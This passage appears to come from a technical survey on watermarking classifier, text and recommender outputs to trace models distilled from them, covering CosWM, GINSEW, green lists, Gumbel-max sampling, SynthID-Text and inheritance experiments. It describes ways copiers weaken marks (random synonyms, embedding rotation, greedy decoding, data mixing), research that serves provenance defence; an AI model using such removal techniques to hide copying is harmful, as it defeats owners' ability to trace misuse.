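In 2026 Karim and colleagues reran CosWM as a baseline for their own method, and the students did not inherit the wave. They used CosWM's published formula and detector with the case study's settings ($\varepsilon=0.05$, frequency 30), the same type of network, and the hundred-class CIFAR-100 dataset. A model counted as marked if its signal-to-noise ratio exceeded 8. Nine of the ten teachers passed, and all ten together averaged 12.2. None of the ten students trained on the teachers' probabilities passed. They averaged 1.2, about what an unmarked model would score.

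A second test used 100 pictures not used in training and compared the owner's key with 1,999 others. It detected the mark in six of the ten teachers and again in no students. Karim and colleagues' own mark, TwinMark, was detected in nine of ten students with the same number of queries.

Several things could explain the difference from the 2022 results. The target class made up 1% of the pictures instead of 10%, so the students had far fewer chances to learn the wave at full confidence. They trained for 30 passes through the data instead of 100. Random cropping and mirroring changed each picture's projection from one pass to the next, which makes individual answers harder to memorise. The students also trained partly on true labels, but CosWM had still worked on CIFAR-10 under that condition. For data with many classes, Charette and colleagues suggest looking for the wave in low-confidence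 answers near 0, whereas this test used pictures of the target class.

Karim and colleagues limit their result to the particular implementations and queries they compared, and do not present it as a general defeat of CosWM. They also note that the weaker detection in the teachers limits what one can conclude about the students. Still, the result fits the theorem, which guarantees the wave only when the student's probabilities are within 0.032 of the teacher's. The students classified only 59% of test pictures correctly, and many of their probabilities were probably further off than that. An owner using a mark this faint should at least train and test a few students of their own before assuming that students will inherit it.

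For classifier scores, TwinMark uses a simpler pattern than a wave. It adds a fixed offset that depends on the key and the class the teacher predicts, so all pictures classified as ships get the same offset. A student has only a hundred offsets to learn, and every picture of a class provides another example of the same offset, which is probably part of why the mark transfers better. However, the pattern no longer varies between pictures of the same predicted class.

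*PDF* (2026) also alters the teacher's scores but takes the key from hardware. Tiny manufacturing differences give each chip its own response, known as a physical unclonable function, which the system uses to alter the scores. A student can then be traced to the particular device its teacher ran on, as well as to the owner. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) extends the idea to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and to models that return a list of features instead of class probabilities. The experiments in *PDF* simulated the chips' responses, including their random errors, and the method had yet to be tested on real hardware.

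## How can generated text carry a keyed signal?

A text service returns words but not the probabilities behind them. DRW studied a simple form of this problem, in which a classifier returns one hard label per query, drawn at random from the marked probabilities. A language model makes such a draw for every token, often several hundred times in one answer, and each draw changes the context for the next.

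Many of these draws hardly matter to the reader. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that still needs a second adjective. "Sugary" would make no sense, but "grey" and "overcast" would both fit, and a random number determines which one appears. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.4 and "overcast" 0.6. The owner can swap the word after the model has written it, change the two probabilities, or replace the random number with one computed from a key.

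### Swapping synonyms

Early methods edit the text after the model generates it. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (2021), the owner selects a set of words and replaces them in the service's answers with marked words, which are either synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, or the same words in American or British spelling. A student trained on the answers picks up the unusual preference for the marked words. To test a suspect model, the owner calculates the share of marked words among all its uses of marked words and their alternatives.

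Copiers can easily remove or weaken such marks. In *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, Zhao, Wang and Li (2023) point out that converting everything to one spelling removes the spelling mark, and that replacing words with random synonyms weakens the other. *CATER* (2022) adds that word frequencies can reveal which words are marked. It therefore makes each replacement depend on a linguistic condition, such as a part of speech, and chooses the conditions so that a word's overall frequency barely changes while its frequency under the condition changes a lot. The method still needs good synonyms, which are scarce for most words.

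### GINSEW: a wave between two halves of the vocabulary

Zhao, Wang and Li, who had built DRW the year before, moved the mark from the words into the probabilities. Their method, GINSEW, splits the vocabulary at random into two secret groups of equal size. At each step the system adds up the model's probabilities for the tokens in each group, which gives two totals, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. It then shifts probability from one group to the other along a cosine:

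$$\tilde Q_1=\frac{Q_1+\varepsilon\,(1+\cos(f_w\,g(x)))}{1+2\varepsilon},\qquad
\tilde Q_2=\frac{Q_2+\varepsilon\,(1-\cos(f_w\,g(x)))}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

Finally, it multiplies every token's probability by $\tilde Q/Q$ for its group, so tokens within a group keep their relative probabilities. This is CosWM's formula for two classes, with half of the vocabulary in place of the target class. As in DRW, the position $g(x)$ depends only on the second token of the customer's input, so the signal has the same value for every token in an answer.

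With "grey" in the first group and "overcast" in the second, the probability of "grey" varies between 0.29 and 0.57 at $\varepsilon=0.2$, the strength used in the main experiments. A reader wouldn't notice this. But the formula makes the same shift when the model has no real choice. If the model is certain that "Obama" follows "Barack", and "Obama" is in the second group, the first group still gets a probability of 0.29 at the top of the wave, although every word in it is wrong. A service that sampled words from these probabilities would make many mistakes. Zhao and colleagues mostly used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the one with the highest total probability. The shift then affects the output mainly where two wordings have similar probabilities.

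To test a suspect model, the owner feeds it inputs, ideally ones that the presumed copier once sent to the owner's model. For each input, the owner computes $g(x)$ and records the probability that the suspect model assigns to the first group at every step of its answer. After dropping low values (below 0.6 in the case study), the owner runs the same periodogram as for CosWM. This requires open-weight access, which Zhao and colleagues assume an arbitrator such as a law-enforcement body would have. With only black-box access, the owner can instead record 1 for each token from the first group and 0 for each token from the second, then search this sequence for the wave. In a single test of the black-box version, the signal-to-noise ratio was 8.35, compared with more than 20 for a copy in the case study that used probabilities.

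The main experiments covered German-to-English translation and adding a final sentence to four-sentence stories. For each task and each kind of mark, Zhao and colleagues trained 20 students on the marked answers and 30 innocent models on the original human-written data, then ranked all 50 by their scores. The table again reports detection as mean average precision, on which a random ranking would score about 0.44. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how much the teacher's output overlaps with a human reference. The "synonyms" columns give the results after the copier replaced words in the student's output with random synonyms.

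| Mark | BLEU, translation | Detection | Detection, synonyms | ROUGE-L, stories | Detection | Detection, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | – | – | 16.5 | – | – |
| Lexical watermark | 33.9 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 15.8 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| CATER | 33.8 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 15.6 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| GINSEW | 34.2 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 16.1 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Results on a second translation dataset were similar. GINSEW is the only mark that clearly survives the synonym attack, and it reduces quality the least. However, the innocent models made for an easier test than those in DRW's experiments, because none had been trained on unmarked outputs from the same teacher.

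Detection also depends on the size of the student model. Detection scores fell to 0.64 for translation and 0.54 for stories when the student had two layers in each half of the network, while students with four or six layers gave perfect rankings. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the smaller students lacked the capacity to learn the signal. They also found no clear peak when the mark's strength was below 0.1. When they mixed marked answers with ordinary data, detection still worked as long as at least half of the training data carried the mark.

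### Green lists

GINSEW perturbs a whole answer in one direction, set by a single token of the input. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) changes the direction at every token. Before the model draws a token, the system hashes the previous one and uses the result to seed a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest. The hash function can include a secret key. A different previous token gives a different split, so a token that is green now may be red two tokens later.

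In the simplest version, the model may use only green tokens. The resulting pattern is easy to detect, because about half of a human writer's tokens would be red when $\gamma=0.5$. But the rule also excludes the right word when that word is red, so the model might be unable to write "Obama" after "Barack".

The soft version gives green tokens a bonus instead. A language model first computes a score for each token, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Adding $\delta$ to a token's score therefore multiplies its weight by $e^\delta$. If $P_G$ is the total original probability of the green tokens, the new probabilities are

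$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{\delta}\,p_k}{e^{\delta}P_G+1-P_G}\ \text{ for green tokens},\qquad
\hat p_k=\frac{p_k}{e^{\delta}P_G+1-P_G}\ \text{ for red tokens}.$$

Suppose "grey" is green, "overcast" is red and $\delta=1$. The weight of "grey" rises from 0.4 to $0.4\times2.718=1.087$, that of "overcast" stays at 0.6, and the new probability of "grey" is $1.087/1.687=0.64$. If instead a red "Obama" has a probability of 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 belongs to green tokens, the same bonus lowers "Obama" only to 0.97. The bonus has little effect when one token is almost certain, which is its main advantage over GINSEW's fixed shift.

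To find the mark, the owner recomputes the lists from the text, counts the green tokens and compares the count $|s|_G$ among $T$ tokens with what chance would give:

$$z=\frac{|s|_G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Detecting the watermark requires neither the model nor the prompt. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token passages with OPT-1.3B, a small open language model, using $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=2$. An unmarked passage would contain about 100 green tokens, and the marked ones averaged 159.5. A threshold of $z=4$, or about 128 green tokens, detected 98.4% of the marked passages. In most of the passages it missed, the model had reproduced memorized text, which left few plausible alternatives for each token.

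With an n-gram window of length one, which is just the previous token, the word "and" always produces the same green list, and a stock phrase that happens to be green counts again each time it occurs. A longer window makes such repetition rarer.

### Gumbel-max sampling

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a scheme that replaces the random number and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. He developed it during a year at OpenAI, where the engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype. Aaronson never published a paper on it, but others have since written out the mathematics.

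For each candidate token $v$, a pseudorandom function takes the token, the last few tokens and the key, and returns a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. Without the key these numbers look like ordinary random draws. The service then outputs the token with the largest value of

$$R_v^{1/p_v},$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for it. The exponent is a handicap. Raising a number below 1 to a high power makes it smaller, so an unlikely token needs an $R_v$ very close to 1 to win.

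In the weather sentence, the exponent is 2.5 for "grey" and 1.67 for "overcast". If the key gives "grey" 0.9 and "overcast" 0.7, raising each number to its exponent gives 0.77 and 0.55, so the service writes "grey". If the key gives them 0.7 and 0.6, the results are 0.41 and 0.43, so the service writes "overcast" even though its number from the key was lower.

Over many keys, "grey" wins in exactly 40% of cases. The chance that $R_v^{1/p_v}$ stays below some value $u$ is the chance that $R_v$ stays below $u^{p_v}$, which is simply $u^{p_v}$. "Grey" wins with a result of $u$ if "overcast" stays below $u$, and summing over all values of $u$ gives

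$$\int_0^1 \underbrace{u^{0.6}}_{\text{overcast below }u}\cdot\underbrace{0.4\,u^{-0.6}}_{\text{grey at }u}\,du=0.4.$$

The same cancellation works for any number of tokens. (The name comes from an equivalent recipe, which adds noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and picks the maximum.)

The evidence of marking is in the tokens' $R$ values, which average 0.5 in a text written without the key. In a marked text, a winning token of probability $p$ has an average $R$ of $1/(1+p)$, which is 0.71 for "grey" and 0.63 for "overcast". For a token that the model was certain of, the average is still 0.5, so such tokens contribute no evidence. According to Aaronson, a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal in the prototype.

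The drawback is that the output is no longer random. With a fixed key, the same prompt always gives the same answer, so a customer who asks for another version won't get one. A repeated phrase can also send the text into a loop, because the same window produces the same numbers again.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text keeps some of the randomness in choosing tokens. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a knockout tournament among candidate tokens. The system hashes the key and the last four tokens into a seed, then uses the seed to compute a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary for each round of the tournament.

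In a three-round tournament, the system draws eight candidate tokens from the model's own distribution, so a likely token may appear several times. It pairs them at random and keeps the token with the higher first-round score in each pair, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the four winners and compares them by their second-round scores, compares the remaining two by their third-round scores, and outputs the final winner.

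A single round is easy to work out for the two weather words. Suppose "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" 0. "Overcast" can only win if both candidates are "overcast", which has a chance of $0.6^2=0.36$, so the chance of "grey" rises to 0.64. (By coincidence, this is what a bonus of $\delta=1$ did.) With the scores reversed, "grey" needs both places and its chance falls to 0.16. If both words have the same score, nothing changes and it stays at 0.4. The four cases are equally likely, and their average is

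$$\tfrac14(0.64+0.16+0.40+0.40)=0.40,$$

exactly the model's original probability.

The green list doesn't balance in this way. With $\delta=1$ and the two words coloured independently, "grey" gets probabilities of 0.64, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, which average 0.41. The difference is small here but grows with $\delta$. A tournament with three candidates in each match instead of two also fails to balance, with an average of 0.412. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for owners who want a stronger mark and accept some loss of quality.

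More rounds leave more evidence in each token, but with diminishing returns, because each round reduces the remaining uncertainty about which token to choose. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds, which would require drawing about a billion candidates per token. An equivalent calculation avoids this by working on the whole list of probabilities at once. For a model with seven billion parameters, it added 0.57% to the time per token. To detect the mark, the owner averages the scores of a text's tokens over all the rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text scores higher.

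The tournament can also be used with synonym substitution, an older way of marking text. *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (2026) describes a system that takes a finished answer, leaves names unchanged, and finds nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that have substitutes suited to the passage. A keyed tournament then picks among the substitutes.

### What "distortion-free" means

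The literature uses "distortion-free" for several different properties, and Dathathri and colleagues sort them from weakest to strongest. The weakest concerns one token. Let $r$ be the random seed that the system derives from the key and the window, and let $P(v\mid r)$ be the chance that the marked service outputs token $v$ under that seed. The mark is distortion-free for single tokens if

$$\mathbb E_r\,[P(v\mid r)]=p_v\quad\text{for every token } v.$$

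Gumbel-max sampling and the two-candidate tournament satisfy this, but GINSEW and the green list do not. In the sections that follow, "distortion-free" has this meaning unless stated otherwise.

A stronger property concerns whole responses. For a prompt $x$ and any possible response $y$, it requires

$$\mathbb E_k\,[P_{\text{marked}}(y\mid x,k)]=P_{\text{model}}(y\mid x),$$

with the average taken over keys $k$. A mark can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Suppose the same window before "grey" or "overcast" occurs twice in one response, with the same probabilities. An unmarked model would pick the same word both times with a chance of $0.4^2+0.6^2=0.52$. Gumbel-max sampling always picks the same word twice, though each choice on its own has the right odds.

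SynthID-Text avoids this through repeated-context masking. The system lists the windows it has already used in a response, and when one recurs, it draws the next token without the mark. Keeping the list across $K$ responses would extend the guarantee to those $K$ responses taken together, but would leave more tokens unmarked. The experiments mostly used $K = 1$, so two answers to the same prompt can still resemble each other more than unmarked answers would. The guarantee in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) also applies to text as a whole, up to a maximum amount of generated text.

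All these definitions average over seeds or keys, but a real service may use one key for months. With the key fixed, the watermark shifts the word probabilities in any particular context away from the model's own. If a one-round tournament favours "grey" after a certain four-token window, "grey" has a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.40 whenever that window comes up, for every customer. Gumbel-max sampling makes the probability either 1 or 0. After another window, the key may disfavour "grey" instead. Readers don't notice because these preferences largely cancel over the many windows in a text, and each chosen word is a reasonable one.

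In this sense a distortion-free mark still depends on the query, though less directly than CosWM does. The query shapes the model's probabilities and the words that come up, but the tilt at each word depends only on the key and the last few tokens. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson says the main technical problem his scheme solved was detecting the mark without knowing the prompt or the model's probabilities. A detector can do this because the scheme favours certain n-grams whatever the prompt was. Since everyone's answers favour the same n-grams, a student model also has a consistent pattern to learn.

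Gumbel-max sampling fits the working definition of a distributed watermark only loosely, because raising a token's probability from 0.4 to 1 is not a small change. The effect on the answer is still small, since the unmarked model could easily have given the same one.

Some outside evidence suggests that a commercial model has such fixed preferences. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked, to write out a forty-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. The numbers differed only in their last digit. The model's preference for a fruit varied by 0.57 between digits, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two sibling models that were unmarked at the time. The result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than for others. An unmarked open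 model also showed a variation of 0.59 in a similar test, so a large variation proves little on its own. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic extended the mark to the two siblings and one of them began to show a variation of the same size and pattern as Fable's, without any refusals.

### Several keys: TextSeal and Keyrings

Two methods from 2026 return to Gumbel-max sampling and use more than one key to restore variety. Meta's *TextSeal* uses two keys. For each token, the service picks the second key with probability $\alpha$ and the first with probability $1-\alpha$, then applies the Gumbel-max rule with the numbers from that key. If the first key leads to "grey" in some context and the second to "overcast", repeated requests give a mixture of both. The mark stays distortion-free for single tokens because either key alone would preserve the model's token probabilities.

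At $\alpha=0$ the method is ordinary Gumbel-max sampling, and at $\alpha=0.5$ variety is greatest. The detector has no record of which key produced which token, so it computes the score for both and combines them. The second key also helps with repeated windows, because the service can use one key the first time a window occurs and the other the second time. It needs an unmarked draw only from the third occurrence on.

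Two keys also suit a common way of speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large one accepts or corrects them. The small model uses the first key for its draft, and the large model uses the second for its corrections. TextSeal was designed partly to expose unauthorised distillation and has been tested for that purpose.

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a method that switches keys by request instead of by token. The service holds $L$ keyrings with $m$ keys each and secretly picks one keyring for each request, so two customers who send the same prompt will probably get answers generated with different keyrings. Mistral tested up to 64 keyrings, with eight keys each in the main series. The service can optionally blend the keyed noise with private random noise, which adds variety but slightly weakens the mark.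 The reported setting uses a correlation of 0.95. Mistral has proved the method's guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

Varying the keys in this way leaves less of the mark for a student to learn, which is a drawback for an owner who worries about copying. A student learns from the answers to many requests, so in any context it can learn only the average over all the keys in use. With one key, the frequency of "grey" in a given context is 0 or 1, typically 0.49 away from the true 0.4. With two equally used keys the typical distance is 0.35, and with 64 keyrings it is about 0.06 or less. This rough calculation, which treats the keys as independent draws, suggests that a mark can be easy to find in a single document even when a student can learn much less of it.

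### Deployment in 2026

Google was the first to watermark text on a large scale, with SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot by 2024. OpenAI had Aaronson's prototype earlier but decided not to use it. Aaronson says its leaders worried mostly that customers would leave for a competitor that didn't watermark its text.

European law has since reduced that worry. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can recognise it. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to KIberblick's *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (2026). Anthropic announced that it would mark text from new Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text, and it applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*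 also listed older models as marked, back to Claude Opus 3. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from October, describes a phased introduction that gives researchers access to the detector first.

Companies introduced these marks to show where a text comes from, not to catch copied models. Aaronson had plagiarism, propaganda and impersonation in mind, and Anthropic says it introduced its mark to comply with the AI Act. According to Anthropic, a positive result means that Claude was probably involved in a text at some point, perhaps only as an editor or translator.

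The difference in purpose affects how the companies apply their marks. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, the mark is on by default in its chat product, Vibe, but customers of its programming interface have to opt in. A copier who collects answers through that interface can therefore leave it off. For six older Claude models, Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or similar settings, which control how random the draws are. Mistral doesn't mark source code, and Anthropic's mark is sparser in code because code leaves fewer free choices. A copier building a programming assistant would thus collect fewer marked tokens than one building an essay writer.

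### Green items in recommender systems

The green-list idea also works for services that return neither text nor class labels. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that suggest the next film or product. The method, GREW, uses a key and the user's history to colour the items, gives similar items the same colour, and adds a bonus only to green items already near the top of the list. On a standard set of film ratings, this raised the share of green items in the top 20 of one model, SASRec, from 33.9% to 58.7%. The right film still appeared in the top ten about as often as before (27.19% of cases, down from 27.23%). Two student models extracted from marked models had z-scores of 5.1 and 6.5, above the paper's threshold of 4 for claiming ownership. That threshold looks too low, however, because the unmarked SASRec model also exceeds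 it. Green items filled 33.9% of its roughly 120,800 places, compared with the 33% expected by chance, which gives a z-score of about 6.9 under the published formula. The formula treats the items as independent draws, but a model that ranks one green film highly tends to rank similar films highly too, and those are also green.

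## Why does a model trained on marked outputs inherit the mark?

Training pushes a student model towards the answers it is trained on, and a marked teacher's answers include the watermark's shift, so the student learns the shift too. The argument applies to both soft labels and randomly drawn hard labels. Whether a real student inherits enough of the mark for a test to detect depends on which parts of each answer the copier keeps and how many examples of the pattern the student sees.

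### The loss argument

Suppose the teacher returns the soft label $\hat q(x)=q(x)+\varepsilon a_K(x)$ and the student gives the probabilities $s(x)$. The usual training loss for this query is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i \hat q_i\log s_i \;=\; -\sum_i \hat q_i\log\hat q_i \;+\; \sum_i\hat q_i\log\frac{\hat q_i}{s_i}.$$

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the student. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only if $s=\hat q$. The student with the lowest possible loss therefore returns the marked probabilities, not the original ones. CosWM's theorem gives the same result for a single wave.

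If the teacher returns hard labels drawn at random from $\hat q$, the student never sees the probabilities, but its expected loss is still $-\sum_i\hat q_i\log s_i$, because class $i$ comes up with probability $\hat q_i$ and then adds $-\log s_i$ to the loss. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions on text. One student learned to match the marked probabilities at every token. Another trained on text written by the marked teacher, as someone copying a chat service would do.

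Suppose the mark raises the probability of "grey" in the weather sentence from 0.40 to 0.64. About 64 of 100 training texts with this context will then continue with "grey". A student that stays at 0.40 has an average loss of 0.770 there, and one that moves to 0.64 has a loss of 0.653. If the mark had raised the probability only to 0.41, moving to 0.41 would have lowered the loss by 0.0002, because the gain shrinks roughly with the square of the shift. The loss is lowest at the marked probability whatever the strength of the mark, but for a faint mark the loss is nearly flat around that minimum, so a student can stop short of it with almost no increase in loss.

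Random draws add noise too. A student would need to see the context about 2,400 times before the random error in the frequency of "grey" fell to 0.01. But detecting the mark doesn't require the student to have learned any one context accurately. Its random errors match the key about half the time, so they largely cancel over thousands of contexts. Whatever it has learned of the mark adds up because it consistently matches the key.

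### TwinMark: a student inherits only what it imitates

If the argument is right, a student should inherit a mark only from the outputs that its loss compares with the teacher's. Karim and colleagues tested this by marking two outputs of the same image classifier. TwinMark adds offsets to the class scores and puts a second mark in the features, the list of numbers the network computes from a picture before it assigns a class. Some services sell these features as an "embedding", which customers use to search for similar pictures.

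The mark in the features sits in their second moments. The first moment of a quantity is its average, and the second moment is the average of its square or, for a pair of quantities, of their product. Let $u(x)$ be the features of picture $x$, scaled to length 1. Over a fixed set of $L$ pictures, the second moments form a table,

$$\Sigma=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}u(x_\ell)\,u(x_\ell)^{\top},$$

whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of features $i$ and $j$. The key supplies a secret message of 64 bits and, for each bit $k$, several secret directions $v_{kj}$ with signs $d_{kj}=\pm1$. The score for that bit is

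$$s_k=\sum_j d_{kj}\,v_{kj}^{\top}\Sigma\,v_{kj}=\sum_j d_{kj}\,\frac1L\sum_{\ell}\big(v_{kj}^{\top}u(x_\ell)\big)^2 .$$

To compute each score, the owner measures how far the features extend along each secret direction, squares and averages the results, then adds the averages for some directions and subtracts those for others. A penalty during the teacher's training pushes each score above or below zero, depending on the bit.

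Averaging helps because a student's features are slightly off for every picture, and errors for different pictures partly cancel in $\Sigma$. Using the measured difference between the two models' tables, Karim and colleagues could guarantee 50 to 60 correct bits in every student trained on the features, more than the 46 the test requires. A bound that added up the errors picture by picture did not guarantee any correct bits.

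For each kind of mark, the experiment used ten teachers trained on CIFAR-100 and two students per teacher. The table gives the average share of wrong bits, which would be about 50% with random guessing.

| Location of the mark | Student imitates features | Student imitates class scores |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2.7% | 48.1% |
| Class scores | 49.7% | 11.4% |

The test found the mark in all ten students that imitated the marked output and in none of the others. Teachers and students had started from the same initial parameters, so shared initial parameters alone did not transfer the mark. Results were similar when one teacher carried both marks, which lowered its accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Students with four other architectures, which shared no initial parameters with the teachers, inherited the feature mark in all 20 cases and the score mark in 19 of 20.

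The score mark transferred well only if the teacher model had been trained with it. When Karim and colleagues added the offsets to a teacher that had already been trained, the test detected them in two of ten student models.

A copier can also escape detection by rotating the embedding. This keeps all distances between pictures, so searches work as before, but the secret directions no longer line up with the embedding and the test fails. Four of five standard removal methods erased the score mark from the students, but they also lowered accuracy by 12 to 19 points. None of the five erased the feature mark.

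### When only the most likely answer gets through

If the service or the copier keeps only the most likely class, the student's training labels hardly contain the mark, because a small shift changes that class only in borderline cases. All the other labels match the unmarked teacher's, so a student that fits them perfectly learns the unmarked teacher's decisions. Borderline pictures may leave a trace of the mark, but a good classifier has few of them. DRW therefore draws its hard labels at random.

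For text, the equivalent is a temperature of zero, at which the service always writes the most likely token. This removes a distortion-free mark completely, because such a mark only decides between tokens that a random draw could have returned. A green-list bonus can still change which token ranks first. At $\delta=1$, it lifts a green token above any red token up to 2.7 times as likely, so "grey" at 0.40 overtakes "overcast" at 0.60 and appears every time, rather than only some of the time as it would under random sampling.

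### Why a longer window is harder to learn

The argument also assumes that the student has enough examples to find the pattern. This is easier when similar queries get similar shifts, because each example then helps the student predict the shifts for many others. If the shift changes unpredictably from one query to the next, the student can only memorise it case by case, as probably happened with CosWM at very high frequencies.

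An n-gram window creates this difficulty in text. The hash gives each window its own random green list, so knowing the list that follows "cold and" doesn't help predict the list that follows "damp and". A window of length zero gives one list for all positions, which is a fixed preference for certain words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a window of one token gives 32,000 lists, and a window of two gives about a billion.

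Gu and colleagues trained their student models on 640,000 passages of 256 tokens, or about 164 million tokens. That averages about 5,100 examples for each possible one-token window but only 0.16 for each possible two-token window. Token pairs are distributed very unevenly in real text, so "of the" appears constantly in the training data and most other pairs never appear.

The teacher and student in these 2024 experiments were both Llama 2 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, so the student already wrote like the teacher and had little to learn except the mark. The table gives median p-values for 200-token passages from the student after it was trained on the teacher's text. A p-value is the chance that text written without the key would score at least as high, and it is typically 0.5 for unmarked text.

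| Mark | Window | Teacher's text | Student's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, $\delta=2$ | 0 | $6\times10^{-16}$ | $2\times10^{-15}$ |
| Green list, $\delta=2$ | 1 | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $8\times10^{-7}$ |
| Green list, $\delta=2$ | 2 | $9\times10^{-18}$ | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 | $1\times10^{-75}$ | $3\times10^{-17}$ |
| Gumbel-max | 3 | $5\times10^{-73}$ | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max | 4 | $4\times10^{-72}$ | 0.3 |

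The window size barely affects the mark in the teacher's own text but strongly affects how well the student learns it. A weaker mark is also harder to detect in the student's text. With a one-token window, halving the strength $\delta$ from 2 to 1 raised the student's p-value from $8\times10^{-7}$ to 0.02.

More training narrows the gap. For the two-token green list, a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities had a median p-value of 0.1, and training it five times as long, on more data, lowered this to 0.012. With a longer window, a student seems to need more examples but still be able to learn the mark.

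Gu and colleagues also tried Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme, which takes its random numbers in order from a long secret list. To vary its outputs, the service can start each text at a different point in the list. With 256 possible starting points, the student that matched probabilities reached a p-value of 0.08, while the one trained on the teacher's text reached 0.0001, the lowest value the test could return. Perhaps a student can infer the starting point from the earlier words of a text and continue from there. If so, a student may learn more from a service that switches keys between requests than the average over keys suggests. However, Mistral's keyrings are unrelated to each other and should be harder to learn than one list with many starting points.

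*Can Watermarks Be Used to Detect Large Language Model Intellectual Property Infringement* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same decline for students that had learned programming from a marked teacher. In tests on about 20,000 tokens of each student's output, the z-score fell from 24.6 for a window of zero tokens to 5.12, 2.11, 1.15 and 0.20 for windows of one, two, three and four tokens. Unmarked students scored between −0.3 and 0.5.

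These results mean the owner faces a tradeoff, because a longer window makes the rule harder for an outsider to work out but also makes the mark harder for a student to learn. The published version of SynthID-Text uses a window of four.

### Mixed training data and radioactivity

Copiers often mix a teacher's answers with other data. If a share $\rho$ of the examples for some context carries the mark and the rest follow the original probabilities, the student's average target is

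$$(1-\rho)\,q+\rho\,(q+\varepsilon a_K)=q+\rho\,\varepsilon a_K.$$

The shift is proportional to the marked share of the training data. When that share is 5%, the shift is a twentieth of its full size, and the owner needs about 400 times as many tokens to reach the same z-score.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a large enough test can still find such a small shift. They used Llama-2-chat-7B as the teacher to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with and without a green-list mark ($\delta=3$, $\gamma=0.25$, two-token window). They mixed the two sets in different proportions and trained a Llama-7B student on each mixture. With access to the student's weights, they got a p-value below $10^{-5}$ when only 5% of the training text carried the mark.

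Gu and colleagues, also using a two-token window, had found a p-value of only 0.1 in students trained entirely on marked text. The results differ mostly because Gu and colleagues tested 200-token passages, while Sander and colleagues scored up to millions of tokens. A p-value of 0.1 means a score about 1.3 standard deviations above chance, and 100 independent passages with that score would together be about 13 standard deviations above chance.

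Since the lists for different windows are unrelated, a student can only show a trace after windows that occurred in its marked training text. The rest of its output adds noise. Sander and colleagues therefore ran marked text from the teacher, ideally the same text the copier trained on, through the student and scored the token that the student predicted at each position. At a marked share of 5%, the p-value was about $10^{-6}$ when one in a thousand of the owner's stored answers had been in the student's training data, and below $10^{-30}$ when one in ten had.

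An owner with black-box access and no record of the copier's queries has to guess which queries to send. Zhao and colleagues measured how this choice affects detection in student models trained on programming. With a one-token window, the z-score was 5.61 for the original training queries, 5.12 for other programming queries and 1.21 for general ones. With a zero-length window, it fell proportionally less, from 27.6 to 11.2, because the same list applies to every kind of text.

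Short windows also have a drawback. With so few lists, the words a model commonly uses may happen to be mostly green or mostly red. If the real green share of unmarked text is 0.26 instead of the nominal 0.25, an innocent model gets a z-score of about 3.3 over 20,000 tokens. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the error went in the other direction, and an unmarked student scored −3.67.

Their remedy, LIDet, sends candidate queries to other available models first. It keeps the queries that produce varied answers with similar green shares across those models, then uses the measured green share $\mu_G$ to move the threshold:

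$$z_{\text{th}}=\alpha+\frac{\mu_G-\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}\sqrt T,$$

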